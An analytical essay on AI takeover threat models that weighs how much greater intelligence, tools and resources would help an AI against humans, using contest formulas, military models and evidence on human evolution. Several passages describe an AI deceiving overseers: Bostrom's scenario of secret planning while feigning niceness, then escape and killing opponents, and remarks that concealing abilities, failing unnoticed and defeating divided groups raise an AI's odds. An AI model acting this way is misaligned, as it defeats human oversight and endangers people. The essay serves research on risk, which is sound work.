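# Returns to cognitive advantage in AI takeover scenarios and the role of tools

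## The argument from greater intelligence to takeover

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would gain control of the world's affairs against the will of humans. Writers have argued since the early 1950s that this could happen, and nearly all of them start from the idea that machines may one day reason better than people. It is harder to say how much an advantage in reasoning helps the side that has it. Humans decide the fate of gorillas, apparently because humans are more intelligent, but clever people often lose to richer or better-armed ones.

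One side's *cognitive advantage* is its superiority in reasoning, planning, learning or speed of thought, not counting what it owns or has permission to do. The *returns to cognitive advantage* are the improvement in results that a given advantage brings. For takeover, the result that matters most is winning a contest. *Power* is the ability to change one's environment, whatever the source of that ability. It helps to define power separately from intelligence, because otherwise the more intelligent side would win by definition.

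### From better thinking to control

Stripped down, the argument for takeover has three steps:

1. AI systems come to exceed humans in cognition, probably by a wide margin.
2. When two sides are in conflict, the more intelligent one gains more power.
3. The gain is so large and so quick that humans cannot respond in time.

A full case also requires showing that the systems would have goals humans would resist. Researchers call the difficulty of preventing this the alignment problem, which is the subject of a large dispute of its own. Even if alignment fails, humans would lose control only if the three steps also hold.

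The mathematician Alan Turing made this argument in a few lines in 1951. He expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and therefore to take control at some stage (excerpted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Most of the debate since then has been about whether the second claim follows from the first.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the growth in intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In an earlier version, Good (1962), people start with a machine that has the potential of a little lizard, spend many times as much to match a human baby's potential, spend slightly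 more to get a baby Newton, then educate it and ask it to design its own successor. Good wrote little about power in either work, apart from a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made power central to the argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he attributes humans' dominant position to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and by the same reasoning the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence.

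Bostrom's book also describes a takeover scenario, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 8*. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. It takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. It would draw on what Bostrom calls superpowers: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower, for example, could out-hack all the world's security engineers and their software together, so it would already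 have overcome everyone else's advantage in numbers and equipment. It is uncertain whether being cleverer than any one person would get an AI that far.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the case into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The premises are that by 2070, people will be able to build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%), and that they will have strong incentives to build them (80%). Systems that would seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, while still looking attractive to deploy (40%). Some will do over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power (65%). This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), and that will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying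 these probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith gave capable AI systems a 40% chance of disempowering humanity, even assuming they were already grabbing power and had caused enormous damage. Of Carlsmith's estimates, this is the most relevant to how much intelligence helps in a contest.

### The step from intelligence to power

Support for this step comes mostly from comparisons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) liken the hope of controlling a hostile superintelligence to small children hoping to control an adult, or gorillas hoping to control humans. These cases show that a wide gap in cognition can go with a wide gap in power. But an adult also has the money, the house keys and a much bigger body. And chimpanzees, as Carlsmith points out, are far more intelligent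 than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the same point in a review of Bostrom's book, writing that perhaps a supercomputer will be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis added that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about takeover, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had attributed too strong a claim to Bostrom. According to MIRI, nobody has to believe that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and the claim is trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being magical or all-powerful. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it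 means that someone has to estimate the returns to intelligence for a given margin and a given opponent, because they no longer follow from the premise.

Carlsmith's definitions assume part of the link from intelligence to power before the argument starts, and this is easy to miss. Carlsmith defines "more intelligent" as better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and the like, and explicitly not as better at achieving objectives. But the AI systems in the six premises qualify by outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith concedes that this standard is imprecise, and that the power a given skill brings can shift dramatically as technology and society change.

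By late 2026, working systems have some of those skills. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents, AI programs that write and correct software over many steps, play a crucial role in AI engineering. AI systems can out-persuade expert humans. The most capable models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour, and some have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward. Chief scientists of leading AI companies have signed a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The claim that machines will outdo people in important kinds of cognition therefore no longer depends on a thought experiment, but the claim about how much this would help them in a conflict still relies on the gorilla analogy.

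### Three kinds of return

People who call intelligence powerful may have quite different payoffs in mind, and evidence for one often turns up as evidence for another.

Good's mechanism is about *self-improvement*, the use of intelligence to build more intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, turned it into a question of economics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph and treats cognition as something one can invest and reinvest. The key issue, in the words of the announcement, *New report*, is whether the process will "die out or blow up". A toy calculation shows how both could happen. Let each unit of improvement make possible *r* further units in the next round, so that the total gain is

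1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

With *r* = 0.5, each round of self-improvement adds half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 2, twice the original gain. With *r* at 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Both cases involve a feedback loop, so finding one does little to show whether the gains will be limited. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that technology already helps people improve technology, and that a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that the loop is fast.

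Intelligence can also be applied to *a task with a fixed goal*, like designing a battery or solving a Rubik's cube. Here the payoff is limited by headroom, the distance between the best present performance and the best possible one. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses. In Grace's example, forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so a designer who works twice as fast will not make forks twice as good. Arithmetic had huge headroom before the calculator, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

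*A contest against an opponent* is different because the opponent sets the standard. A small edge can be very valuable if it is enough to win, and the value of further skill need not decline while the other side keeps competing. But the other side can also invest in improving. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with trials turning out much as before. A lead in skill raises the chance of winning more in some contests than in others, and economists and game theorists have formulas for this relationship.

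Takeover is a contest, so this last return decides the outcome. The other returns matter when they affect the contest. Self-improvement can widen the gap between the sides before it begins, and success at fixed tasks, such as designing a cheaper drone or finding a profitable trading strategy, gives a side resources to use in it.

### Tools, resources and access

Those means include tools, resources and access. A *tool* is an artefact, program or procedure outside an agent's own reasoning that extends what the agent can do, such as a telescope or a spreadsheet. *Resources* are the quantity of money, computing power, people, machines, weapons and other means that a side commands. *Access* covers the permissions, rights and positions that let an agent use tools and resources. A bank clerk and a burglar may be equally clever, but the clerk has the combination to the safe and a job that allows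 them to open it.

Much of Carlsmith's account of how an AI might gain power concerns factors other than its intelligence. More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, but it would have to hack, buy, rent or manufacture that computing power, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. The value of hacking skill depends on the defences it meets, which defenders may by then have strengthened with their own AI. An AI that far outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform the best human organisations using the best available technology. Grace stresses that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president, and that humans may choose not to extend such privileges to AI systems. If an AI's owners collect the proceeds of its work, its talent enriches them rather than the AI.

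### A fast explosion and a fast takeover

Bostrom calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough for one side to dominate all its rivals together. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the situation. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

The usual modern example is the atomic bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* holds that true superintelligence would confer a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons, and that the United States could have used its early monopoly to win outright but had too many scruples. But a commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) argued that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a great deal of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing, and would hardly have collapsed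 after losing a few cities. Since it is disputed whether even a nuclear monopoly would have been decisive, we should be slow to assume that a lead in reasoning would be.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. If its productivity rose 10,000-fold, it would produce on the scale of $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought that very fast changes in capability could nevertheless produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

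The speed of AI improvement matters a good deal, but it is different from the speed of a takeover. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A *fast takeover* is one that AI systems complete within days to months, before others can respond effectively. Carlsmith separates several more things that people group together as "take-off". Progress can be quick without departing from earlier trends, and many rivals can stay roughly level while it happens.

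An intelligence explosion might happen inside a few data centres and leave the resulting system with no factories, allies or authority to act. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a related point about economic growth, that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Takeover could also happen without an explosion. Grace outlines one version of the argument in which AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources because they are better at getting them. Carlsmith adds that no single system would have to end up in control, just as chimpanzees are powerless today even though no one human or institution rules the world.

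### What tools do to an advantage

People disagree about how tools and other outside means change the value of a cognitive advantage. Some think tools increase it. Carlsmith, for example, counts creating and using technology better than humans among the key things that would make advanced AI formidable. A tool that makes extra skill more valuable in this way is a *complement* to skill. Others think tools reduce the advantage, because a tool can be a *substitute* that makes extra skill less valuable. Grace suggests that an AI artist would easily outpace someone making pictures in 2015, but might have little speed advantage over someone using an image generator in late 2022. The most radical view is that power never came from intelligence alone, and that a genius cut off from a society's accumulated knowledge, trading partners and institutions can do very little. If that is right, people who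 compare humans with gorillas are crediting individual brains with what whole societies built.

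## How an advantage in skill changes the odds of winning

The value of a small advantage varies with the contest. A slightly better chess player wins slightly more often than a rival, while a bidder who offers slightly more at an auction wins every time. Any claim that tools raise or lower the value of intelligence therefore depends on an assumption about how strength affects the chance of winning. A little algebra makes that assumption explicit.

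### A formula for contests

Suppose two sides have strengths *x* and *y*. The usual formula for the first side's chance of winning is

*P* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly the outcome depends on the difference in strength. With *m* = 0, every contest is a coin toss. With *m* = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and as *m* grows, the stronger side's chance approaches certainty. The economist Gordon Tullock made this formula standard in the study of lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings have the same structure.

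Strength has to come from somewhere. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, treat it as the output of many inputs, such as the players and coaches behind a sports team. The simplest rule is to multiply skill by resources, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. (It can't always. A brilliant engineer with no factory builds nothing, and handicap chess, in which the better player starts with fewer pieces, tests how far the exchange goes.)

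Suppose side A has skill 2 and one unit of resources, and side B has skill 1 and ten units. A could be an AI system that reasons twice as well as its opponents, who have ten times its computers, money and staff. A's strength is 2 and B's is 10, so with *m* = 1, A wins 2/12 of the time, or 17%.

The same 17% arises in a research race where the side with the best idea wins and A produces two ideas while B produces ten. If all twelve come from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the best, so A's chance of winning is two in twelve. Jia and colleagues review a proof that innovation contests of this kind are equivalent to the formula with *m* = 1. The equivalence depends on both sides drawing from the same pool. If A can have ideas that nobody on B's side could ever have, B's extra attempts don't help, just as having more gorillas would not bring gorillas closer to inventing the rifle.

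### Giving both sides the same tool

Now suppose both sides get the same tool and their resources stay as they were.

The tool might multiply skill. Software that lets everybody get through ten times as much analysis would raise A's skill to 20 and the skill of each person on B's side to 10. A's lead over each of them would grow from 1 unit to 10, but the two sides' strengths would be 20 and 100, so A would still win 17% of the time. In this formula, multiplying both strengths by the same number never changes the odds.

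A tool that adds the same amount to both sides' skill, such as a reference book that gives everyone the same answers, hurts A. If it adds 8, A's skill rises from 2 to 10 and B's from 1 to 9. The gap is still 1, but A was twice as skilled as B and is now only 11% more skilled. Their strengths are now 10 and 90, so A's chance of winning drops to 10%.

It is also possible for a tool to make results depend much more steeply on skill. Imagine a job with four stages, where the quality of the result is the product of the quality at each stage. Before the tool arrives a worker handles one stage, and with the tool the same worker handles all four. Being twice as good at every stage then gives a result 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as good. A's strength becomes 16 against B's 10, and A wins 62% of the time. (B's skill of 1 stays at 1 when raised to the fourth power, but this isn't a trick of the units.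 Skills of 6 and 3 would give the same 62%.)

| Shared tool | Skill of A and B | Strength of A and B | A wins, *m* = 1 | A wins, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 2 and 10 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Multiplies skill by 10 | 20 and 10 | 20 and 100 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Adds 8 to skill | 10 and 9 | 10 and 90 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Raises skill to the fourth power | 16 and 1 | 16 and 10 | 62% | 80% |

The last column shows a more decisive contest. With *m* = 3, A's chance of winning falls from 17% to under 1% without a tool, but rises from 62% to 80% with the four-stage tool. Greater decisiveness helps whichever side has more total strength, even if the other side is cleverer, and never changes which side is the favourite. In this example, B is the favourite unless A's skill advantage, after the tool has acted on it, exceeds a factor of ten. A twofold advantage exceeds that threshold only if the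 tool raises skill to a power above about 3.3.

"Tools amplify intelligence" can therefore mean several things. A tool may widen the absolute gap in skill, as the analysis software does, which by itself doesn't change the odds. It may widen the ratio of skills, perhaps because better reasoners find more uses for it, and this does change the odds. If A's skill rose 20-fold while B's rose 10-fold, A's strength would be 40 and B's 100, giving A a 29% chance of winning. A tool may also change the odds by making the contest more decisive. The outcome may become more sensitive to skill alone, as in the four-stage job, or to strength as a whole, which means a higher *m*.

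All of this assumes that both sides have the tool. If only A had a tool that multiplied its skill by five, the fight would be even, and A could keep acquiring more tools that the other side lacks.

### Why complementarity does not settle the matter

Economists have a precise test for whether a tool is a complement to skill. Write strength as a function of skill *s* and tool quality *t*. The tool is a complement if

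∂²*x* / ∂*s*∂*t* > 0

This expression is a *cross-derivative*. It is positive when a better tool increases how much strength an extra unit of skill adds. It is clearly positive for the analysis software, since an extra unit of skill used to add one unit of analysis for each unit of resources and now adds ten, but the software left A's chance of winning at 17%.

A complement can even hurt the more skilled side. Suppose a tool doubles each side's skill and then adds 8. A goes from 2 to 12 and B from 1 to 10. A gains more than B, as expected from a complement, but the strengths are now 12 and 100, and A's chance of winning falls to 11%.

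What counts in a contest of ratios is whether the tool increases the *percentage* gain from extra skill. The corresponding test uses the logarithm of strength:

∂² ln *x* / ∂*s*∂*t*

A tool that multiplies skill leaves the ratio between a stronger and a weaker user's skill unchanged. One that adds the same amount to everyone's skill shrinks the ratio, and one that raises skill to a higher power increases it. A tool can therefore complement skill and still shrink the ratio, which is easy to miss when reading evidence about work. If a program raises the output of good programmers by ten tasks a week and of weak ones by nine, it complements skill, but the weak programmers may still have improved by a larger factor.

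### Ratios and gaps

These results depend on ratios deciding the contest. Hirshleifer proposed a rival formula in which the absolute difference in strength decides it:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

In this formula, *k* plays the same role as *m* in the other one. With *k* = 0.1, A has a 31% chance of beating B without a tool. The software that multiplies both sides' strength by ten cuts that chance to 0.03%, because it widens the gap in strength from 8 to 80. Under the other formula, the same software doesn't change A's chance.

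Hirshleifer thought a formula based on the ratio of the two sides' strengths suited idealised clashes, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought one based on the difference suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted, which sounds more like most real conflicts. Jia and colleagues note that putting the logarithm of strength into the difference formula gives the ratio formula. The choice between them therefore depends partly on what scale is used to measure strength, and researchers who have compared such models on real data have struggled to tell them apart.

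The Elo ratings that chess players use are a familiar logarithmic scale. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91, and an 800-point lead about 0.99, because every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A's position against B is like being 280 points behind, and the four-stage tool would put A about 80 points ahead. Ratings come from results, however. A high one records what a player's reasoning, preparation and nerves achieve together against a particular set of opponents, and it can't be used as independent evidence that reasoning is what won.

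### How decisive real contests are

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, used records of wins and losses to estimate the steepness of 15 kinds of competition. They measured steepness as the number of levels between a typical pair of competitors, where a competitor one level above another wins 73% of the time. The estimates were 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.73 for men's international football. Dominance contests between animals were far steeper, at 8.74 for a group of domestic dogs and 100.58 for captive hyenas. Leaving luck aside, the better of two typical opponents would win about 66% of the time at Scrabble, 76% at chess, and practically always among the hyenas.

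These numbers depend on the competitors as well as the game. Chess has many levels of skill between beginner and grandmaster, but a tournament for masters covers only a few of them. Jerdee and Newman suspect that sports look shallow because people prefer to watch and play close matches. Nobody would choose the sides in a conflict between humans and a hostile AI to make it close, so the shallowness of sports is weak evidence that the result would be close.

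Their model also includes luck by letting a coin toss settle a fraction of contests, regardless of strength. If that fraction is 20%, even an infinitely strong side loses one time in ten. In the example with *m* = 3 and no tool, this much luck would raise A's chance from under 1% to 11%. The evidence for such luck was weak in games and sports but strong in many of the social hierarchies.

The odds also depend on which side gets to try again. With *m* = 1, A's 17% chance of winning a single round falls to 7% if it must win two rounds out of three. If A needs only one success and its failures have no consequences, four independent attempts give it a 52% chance. An AI that can fail unnoticed therefore has much better odds than one that humans would shut down after its first failed attempt.

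Models of conflict with AI generally assume a value for decisiveness, because nobody has measured it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two players racing towards superintelligence. The leader's chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as Hirshleifer's, and its steepness depends on how uncertain the technology is. With no uncertainty, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) assumes that extreme, a "jungle" in which any stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes an AI whose takeover attempts always succeed. These simplifications are reasonable for studying what an AI would want to do, but the models can't support a claim that the cleverer side wins, because they assume it.

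Better numbers will be hard to get. According to Jia and colleagues, few researchers have estimated contest functions even for ordinary conflicts, partly because outsiders can't observe effort directly. In war, for example, morale and logistics matter a great deal, but nobody knows how to add them to a count of soldiers.

### Quality against numbers

Military theory has a different way to weigh skill against resources. Early in the twentieth century, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles as two forces wearing each other down. When soldiers fight a series of duels, a force's fighting strength is the quality of each soldier times the number of soldiers. Under this *linear law*, a side outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers ten times as good to match the other side's strength.

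With guns, every soldier can fire at any enemy in range, so each side loses soldiers at a rate equal to the number of enemies times their quality. A larger force benefits twice from its numbers, because it fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the *square* of its number. Under this *square law*, a side outnumbered ten to one needs 100 times the quality to match its enemy, and 250 gunners whose weapons each do the work of sixteen rifles can match only 1,000 riflemen.

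If A has twice B's quality but B has ten times A's numbers, B wins a fight to the end under either law. B keeps 80% of its force under the linear law and 99% under the square law. These models have no randomness. Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of the ratio formula as *m* goes to infinity, where the side with more fighting strength is certain to win.

Skill can also help by changing which law applies. If A can meet B's ten units one at a time, being ten times as good is enough. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Ant warfare*, tested this idea first in the video game *Age of Empires II*. On open ground, a small army of strong Teutonic Knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen, but where water funnelled the attackers, nine Knights could kill as many as 70. The team then set 20 large Australian meat ants against as many as 200 small Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died when strips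 of wood broke up the arena floor.

The square law is far from universal, even for guns. In *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price used data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey it, but shows a lasting asymmetry between attack and defence. It is hard to say which law, if either, would fit a struggle between humans and AI systems. Copies of a program might be able to concentrate on one target very well, whereas ten thousand security engineers can't all act against one intruder at once.

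### Why skill keeps paying when the prize is fixed

Many contests have a fixed prize, such as the award in a lawsuit or the seat in an election. The formula shows why extra skill can still keep improving a contestant's odds of winning.

Suppose B's strength stays at 10 while A's starts at 2 and keeps doubling. With *m* = 1, A's chance of winning rises from 17% to 29%, 44%, 62%, 76% and 86%. The doublings near equal strength add the most, and later ones add less and less. In general, a 1% increase in a side's strength adds about *m* × *P* × (1 − *P*) percentage points to its chance of winning, *P*. When the sides are even, this is a quarter of a point with *m* = 1 and three quarters with *m* = 3.

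B will probably improve too, though. If A doubles its strength and B then does the same, A's chance of winning returns to 17%, and its next doubling would help it as much as the last one did. Each side still benefits greatly from its own improvement, but together they gain nothing, and both have spent effort. Grace concludes that an AI might well beat humans in a zero-sum contest, but could not get more out of the situation than humans ever did.

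### What the formulas leave out

The examples treat B as a single opponent, and that assumption matters more than any of the tools. Suppose instead that B is ten separate groups, each with skill 1 and one unit of resources, and that A can fight them one at a time. Suppose also that the winner of each fight takes the loser's resources, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) assumes. With *m* = 1, A wins the first fight with probability 2/3, the second with 4/5, the third with 6/7, and so on. Its chance of winning all ten is 27%, compared with 17% against a united B. With *m* = 3, its chance is 87%, compared with under 1%.

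Gans describes a similar process, in which an AI takes from the weakest first and uses the proceeds to overpower the next weakest, but the model assumes that no coalitions form. The outcome could therefore depend on whether humans would unite against an AI or some would side with it, even if everyone agreed on how intelligent it was.

Hiding information can help A as much as a divided opponent can. The formula includes only the strength each side commits, and B will commit little if it doesn't know it is in a fight. If B thinks A is harmless and uses only two of its ten units, A's chance of winning rises from 17% to 50%. An AI that concealed its abilities would improve its odds in this way without becoming more capable.

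Finally, either side may prefer not to fight. If the prize is worth 100 to A and fighting would lose it 20, a 17% chance of winning means an expected loss of about 3. At 62% the expected gain is about 42, but a peaceful bargain worth 50 would still be better. Deterrence works by raising the losses from fighting, and it can hold back a side that would probably win. Peace is unstable under the ratio formula, because if neither side commits anything and they split the prize, the smallest commitment by one of them raises its chance from 50% to 100%, so one side always defects. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, both sides can sensibly stay at peace, and a side that cares less about the prize may give in. In one of his examples, the side that values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units, while the side that values it at 100 commits none and still keeps 7% of the prize.

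Greater capability can change an AI's incentive to fight as well as its odds of winning. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) assumes that a more capable AI depends less on humans, suffers less from a conflict and bargains from a stronger position. But a more capable AI might still depend on humans. If it needed people to run the power stations, for example, it could have good reason not to start a war even if it were certain to win.

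## Human power: individual brains or accumulated tools

The contest formulas need evidence from real contests, and people most often cite humans' victory over every other species. Humans are born with better brains than chimpanzees, but they have also acquired tools such as ploughs, vaccines and rifles.

### Guns did not grow on trees

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that human power comes from brains. For ages, animals fought with claws, shells and poisons, and no species won outright. Humans, whom Yudkowsky calls the Squishy Things, had none of these weapons. An observer judging them by their bodies would have ruled out steel, because bodies can't melt metal, and flight for another ten million years, because evolution is slow, but humans got both by thinking. Yudkowsky writes that people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown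 on trees", and that people who ask where an AI would find money forget that humans invented money.

Tools do come from intelligence, but no single thinker came up with the gun. People learned to smelt iron many centuries before others learned to mix gunpowder, and most people who own a gun couldn't make one. Intelligence produced guns over the whole history of our species, but the argument for takeover depends on a claim about particular agents who reason better than their opponents today.

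In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann and fellow researcher Lukas Gloor debate someone's remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. Baumann answered that a human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does. Gloor pointed out that early humans drove large animals to extinction on several continents with very little equipment. Those humans did have spears, though, and they worked together. Gloor's better point is that even a society that did everything it could to produce capable chimpanzees wouldn't get them very far. The human brain was certainly necessary, because accumulated knowledge is useless to a brain that can't absorb it, but it is less clear how much the brain achieves by itself.

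### The same brains with less history

The rival account attributes human power to what people pass on to each other. Its best-known source is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, and several writers have since used this account to argue against the comparison between humans, chimpanzees and AI.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) grants that individual humans beat chimpanzees at many cognitive tasks, but not all, since chimpanzees have better working memory. Humans stand out because they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate well within their groups. Those traits eventually gave them a language that can express complex ideas and technology that each generation improves, which no other species has. Neither was fully developed when the human brain evolved. The first humans could presumably have learned physics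 if someone had been there to teach them.

The dates fit fairly well with the view that human power comes mainly from accumulated tools. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, people have looked like us for 200,000 years but began acting like us only about 50,000 years ago. The article suggests that a specialisation of the brain, perhaps for language, explains the change, so brains may not have stayed the same throughout. But even counting from 50,000 years ago, about three quarters of the time had passed before anybody farmed. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* adds that since the scientific revolution people have increased the distances they can measure in space about a trillionfold, with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. In their view, Newton differed from Archimedes mainly in having more predecessors to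 learn from.

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching a single pot of water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, but Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with others better, using banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice could hope for at most an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that without all this, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

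The comparison between Alice and Bob sets a modest difference in intelligence against tens of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which would outweigh almost any personal quality, including strength and courage. We can infer little from Alice's poverty about how she would do against Bob if they both lived in America.

### What being cleverer buys today

Grace thinks even among people with the same technology, being cleverer gives surprisingly little advantage. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are more intelligent than average, but not by much. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force. Grace also notices that many people who become very successful through cognitive skill do so by displaying it, like writers and comedians. Scientists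 and engineers, who use such skills to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous.

Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that societies don't choose their cleverest people as leaders. The table gives average scores for Swedish men in several occupations, in standard deviations above the mean for all men. Two standard deviations above the mean correspond to an IQ of 130.

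| Occupation | Score above the mean | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on the army tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. So leading a large company must take a good deal besides the ability those tests measure. But bigger companies do have higher-scoring bosses, and a modest difference in average scores can mean a large difference in the odds of becoming one. Suppose the scores of large-company bosses follow a bell curve as wide as everyone else's, but centred 0.85 standard deviations higher. Then each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of being such a boss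 by *e*^0.85, or about 2.3, and a man with an IQ of 130 is about five and a half times as likely to be one as a man of average IQ. Some of that may reflect schooling or family rather than better decisions, but it is still a considerable return, even though only about one boss in eight would score above 130.

Grace doubts the usual reply that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to show what a very large cognitive advantage would do. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be comparable to the gap between amateur and random play. Vinding notes that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

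Chess may be a poor example, though, because grandmasters have spent years studying other people's games. The wide range in ratings partly reflects differences in accumulated knowledge, and could exist even if the players' brains were very similar. So the reply still partly holds, and data on IQ and earnings are good evidence about an AI slightly cleverer than the best humans but weak evidence about one far beyond them.

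### One mind against a hundred thousand

Grace's other objection is that people confuse what a person does with what a society does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an extraordinarily able scientist, worked on it. If people expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to build still better weapons quickly, Grace says, they are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI twice as smart as any human also would not get to use technology twice as good, though it could afford a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy.

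This holds where people's efforts add up. But as in the research race, having more people doesn't help against a side with ideas that nobody else could have. Grace gives an example in a footnote where several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 then surpasses all of humanity, though it is only slightly better than the best human mathematician. Such an AI might out-think everybody in a few fields while matching only a very small economy in others. The fields where it leads may not include any that would help it take power.

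### Why the leap from chimpanzees was so sudden

In the few million years since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, humans became far more capable, faster than anything before them. Some people infer that AI will at some point make a similar jump. Christiano replies, in a passage Ngo quotes and criticises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or culture. When an ability has not been selected for, a simple change can improve it a great deal. Selection also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on knowledge, even if it makes their group much stronger. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness all along, so they should pick up the simple improvements as they go, which would make progress smoother.

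Ngo finds this plausible but far from convincing. Culture may not be much use to a species until it is already good at learning. Imagine a skill that passes from one learner to the next until somebody gets it wrong. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*, the average length of the chain is

1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.9 that is 10 people, and with *p* = 0.95 it is 20. Animals that copy slightly better keep their discoveries for twice as long, which gives them much more time to build on them. In that case there could have been a sudden jump even if selection had favoured culture from the start. Ngo also doubts that AI researchers will spot every simple improvement, since their field once dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after a critical book. Ngo gave a 50% probability that there are simple changes that would make animals much better at accumulating culture,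 and only a 30% probability that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

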